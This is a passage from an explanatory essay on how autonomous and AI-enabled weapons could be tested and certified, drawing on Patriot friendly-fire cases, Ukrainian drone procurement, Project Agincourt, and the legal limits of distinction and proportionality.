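Something similar happened to the Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The earlier figure may have been accurate when it was measured, but it no longer applied once the jamming changed.

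Learned components give an adversary more ways to attack a system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit autonomous weapons, lists poisoned training data, misleading inputs and electronic attack.

Some parts of a system are beyond an enemy's control, such as a mechanical stop that keeps a gun from turning towards a camp, so evidence about them still holds in combat. For target recognition, testers can hire people to play the enemy and report the worst error rate those people cause in a fixed time, rather than an average. The approval can list the countermeasures tested and lapse when the enemy introduces others. Under American rules, new countermeasures can already be a reason for another review.

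That approach keeps the idea of an operating domain but makes the domain smaller and shorter-lived. A certificate for the Excalibur might have lasted six weeks. The hired opponents will also miss some tricks that a real enemy, with more time and a stronger motive, will find.

### Mistakes that nobody counts

Regulators can count engine shutdowns because crews notice them, but failures in war can be harder to establish. After the F/A-18 was hit, the Navy believed for ten days that White had ejected and was hiding or had been captured, according to UPI, even though he was an American officer flying beside his squadron commander. When a drone destroys a car behind enemy lines, the people who know who was inside may be dead, and both governments have reasons to misreport the strike.

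A partial remedy is to count the errors that come before a wrongful shot. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the invasion. A log of every aircraft that the software classified as a missile, whether or not anyone fired, might have exposed the overly broad criteria early. Some crews did notice false tracks. An account in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who saw operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real.

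Armed forces can adapt the civil approach to friendly fire fairly well, because they know where their own aircraft were and can check the classifications afterwards. Nobody keeps such a record of civilians, so the approach helps them much less with the deaths of people on the other side.

Armed systems also gain little operating experience in representative conditions. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, twelve years after its previous war. Its 1991 record provided little evidence of how well it could tell aircraft from missiles because, according to published reports, crews then were under orders to fire only in self-defence or on a specific command.

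Cheap drones can accumulate service experience much faster. If one version flies 500 missions a day for six weeks, it completes 21,000, and a record without friendly fire would support a friendly-fire rate below about 1 in 7,000 missions. Such a record would help find common faults, provided that somebody knows what each drone hit. However, it may be weaker evidence for later versions, because makers may redesign a drone's radio, camera and software within a year. Downer argues that an old record supports a new airliner because the design has hardly changed.

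### Who hears about failures and who can act

Openness is risky in war because an enemy can exploit a published weakness. The Defense Science Board released only a summary of its findings on Patriot and kept the full report secret. Even allies had trouble sharing information. According to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, the British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because American technical data arrived in formats that British systems couldn't use. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

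The people who approve, operate and fly near a weapon need these reports more than the public does, so a confidential system like the one NASA runs for pilots could work under military secrecy. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, suggest two records, partly inspired by aviation. A public database would list types of autonomous function, such as facial recognition, with their known risks. Each weapon's developer would keep a fuller record, probably secret, of how the weapon's functions interact and who is responsible for them.

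Internal reporting does little good if nobody has to respond. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational-test office, cites a glide bomb whose Navy testers recommended analysing an error in its wind estimates. Nobody acted, and the weapon missed targets in Iraq in January 2001. Secrecy makes such neglect easier because outsiders can't ask about warnings they don't know about.

Independence is even harder to achieve, because the government that approves a weapon also buys it and needs it. Refusing approval could mean losing a war, a risk civil regulators rarely face. The US military deployed the PAC-3 in war after four troubled operational tests, and DOT&E acknowledged at about that time that the pressures of war had led the military to deploy weapons without adequate testing.

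Yet one military body did act much like a strict regulator in 2003. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the Army's Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The Air Force had the power to intervene because it controlled Patriot's operations, and it had a motive because the batteries, which it didn't operate, endangered its own pilots. Civilians in the area had no military service to act for them. An army could imitate this arrangement by giving a veto to someone whose only duty is to represent civilians, though that person would still work for the same government.

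### When holding fire costs lives

Hawley points out that the Air Force's restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to shoot. Luckily, no more missiles came after that.

A rough calculation shows that firing at an unidentified track can save lives on average even when most shots hit friendly aircraft. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 people, a friendly aircraft carries two, and interceptors always hit. If *p* is the chance that the track is a missile, holding fire would lose 20*p* lives on average and firing would lose 2(1 − *p*). Firing would lose fewer lives when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At that threshold, ten shots out of eleven would hit friendly aircraft, and firing would kill as many people as it saved. If *p* were 20%, four shots out of five would still hit friendly aircraft,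 but firing would save more people than it killed.

The calculation does not justify firing at every doubtful track. With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, the odds that a random track was a missile were about 1 to 4,600. The radar and identification signals would have to raise those odds about 450-fold before firing became the less deadly choice. Even so, a general rule of holding fire when in doubt can do harm when the weapon is defensive. An offensive drone can usually break off and lose only a target, though a missile launcher left alone may fire later.

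Designers can sometimes find a partial fallback. A Pentagon official told UPI that crews could exclude aircraft from the targets while still engaging ballistic missiles automatically. If that exclusion relied on the same classification, it would not have saved either jet, because the software had labelled one an anti-radiation missile and tracked the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which protect aircraft based on their position as well as their classification.

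Giving a human time to decide helps less than it seems to. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but they needed information that contradicted the computer and training that encouraged them to look for it.

### Trust earned in combat

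Ukraine has relied instead on evidence from combat since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Its drone units work directly with manufacturers to change radios, antennas and software within weeks when Russian jamming changes. Under a government bonus scheme, units upload videos of their strikes and, once analysts have checked them, earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. Combat results therefore help determine which drones the army buys.

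In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", MeriTalk reports. They promise that no system will be "declared ready on paper", and want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixes of systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a follow-up memorandum of 30 November, which sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new command to begin operating. According to the memorandum, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation in time.

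Combat provides excellent evidence about some aspects of a system's performance, because the system faces real jamming and a determined enemy, and its operators are tired. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated in 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operator's skill. A manufacturer's demonstration would be unlikely to reveal this failure rate.

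But success in combat is hard to measure. After the 1991 war, the Pentagon claimed that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. It later cut its estimate to 70% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. Congressional auditors put the figure closer to 9%, and an MIT professor put it near zero. According to Hawley, the Army's pride in that war led to complacency and unwarranted trust in automatic mode. Crew skill can also distort the results. If the best crews earn the most points and use them to buy one model, that model will look better than it is.

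Wrongful harm can go unrecorded. Suppose drone A destroys 398 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones, while drone B destroys 475 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones. An army that ranks drones by confirmed military hits will buy B, even though it hit more than twelve times as many civilian vehicles. Video doesn't reliably reveal civilian hits, because a blurred picture may not show who was driving. Autonomy is also most useful where jamming cuts the radio link, and without that link a drone can't send back video of its last seconds.

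Project Agincourt's standard could therefore select effective weapons without showing whether they can tell legitimate targets from others. Its leaders could correct for this by scoring each system on mistaken targets as well as military ones, and by running exercises with realistic civilian traffic where the legitimate targets are known. Hawley favours trust built through experience. He adds that such trust is specific to a situation, and that crews must learn when to scrutinise the machine. Crews could therefore infer little about how a weapon would perform in a town from its record of destroying tanks on an empty front.

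### Judgements that no test can certify

A deeper objection is that some decisions in war have no agreed correct answer to test a system against. The law requires distinction, which means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. It also requires proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must make these judgements for each attack. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and for limits on the rest. Many countries in the UN talks want a binding treaty along similar lines.

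Suppose a missile launcher stands beside a block of flats with ten people inside. Whether destroying it justifies the danger to them depends on whether it is about to fire at a city or has run out of fuel, and on whether the army could safely attack it tomorrow instead. The camera image shows none of this, and two conscientious commanders might disagree. Testers can't calculate an error rate without knowing which decisions were errors. Distinction rests on firmer facts, but it still raises questions like those Conn and colleagues ask about facial recognition, such as whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering.

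Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the weapons should be compared with people, who often judge badly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers because they don't act from fear, anger or revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. If a weapon misidentifies fewer targets than people do under the same conditions, refusing to use it could lead to the deaths of innocent people.

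This reply is strong for identification, because testers can place known vehicles on a range and compare machines with crews. But equal average error rates may hide a much larger worst case for machines, because a thousand copies of a network can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas soldiers make different mistakes. The comparison is barely possible for proportionality, since there is no agreed measure of how well commanders judge it.

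Even debates about reliability can proceed without measurements. The Arms Control Association reports that in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for that purpose. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that Anthropic was not "a reliable partner", according to The Cipher Brief. He said that it had questioned the use of its software in a raid in Venezuela and that its terms ruled out uses such as directing interceptions. These objections concerned Anthropic's conduct and did not address Amodei's claim about the models' reliability. That claim was about general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle how reliable a small network built to recognise one kind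 of vehicle might be.

One way to respect both sides is for a commander to judge proportionality for a particular area and period, while the certificate covers only what engineers can measure, such as how often the weapon mistakes a lorry for a launcher and how far its fragments fly. The commander's judgement must stay valid until the weapon strikes. If civilians come near a launcher once every four hours on average, the chance that some have arrived since the commander looked is about 4% after ten minutes and 22% after an hour. This is a practical reason for the limits on time and area that the Red Cross wants.

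Some opponents would still object, however accurate the weapon proved in tests, because they think it is wrong for a machine to select a person to kill. Defenders can answer that a person chose to launch the weapon and remains responsible, as with an artillery shell. Certification could weaken that answer if a commander charged with a reckless attack could cite an official finding that the weapon was safe. The certificate would therefore have to state plainly which judgements it left to the commander.
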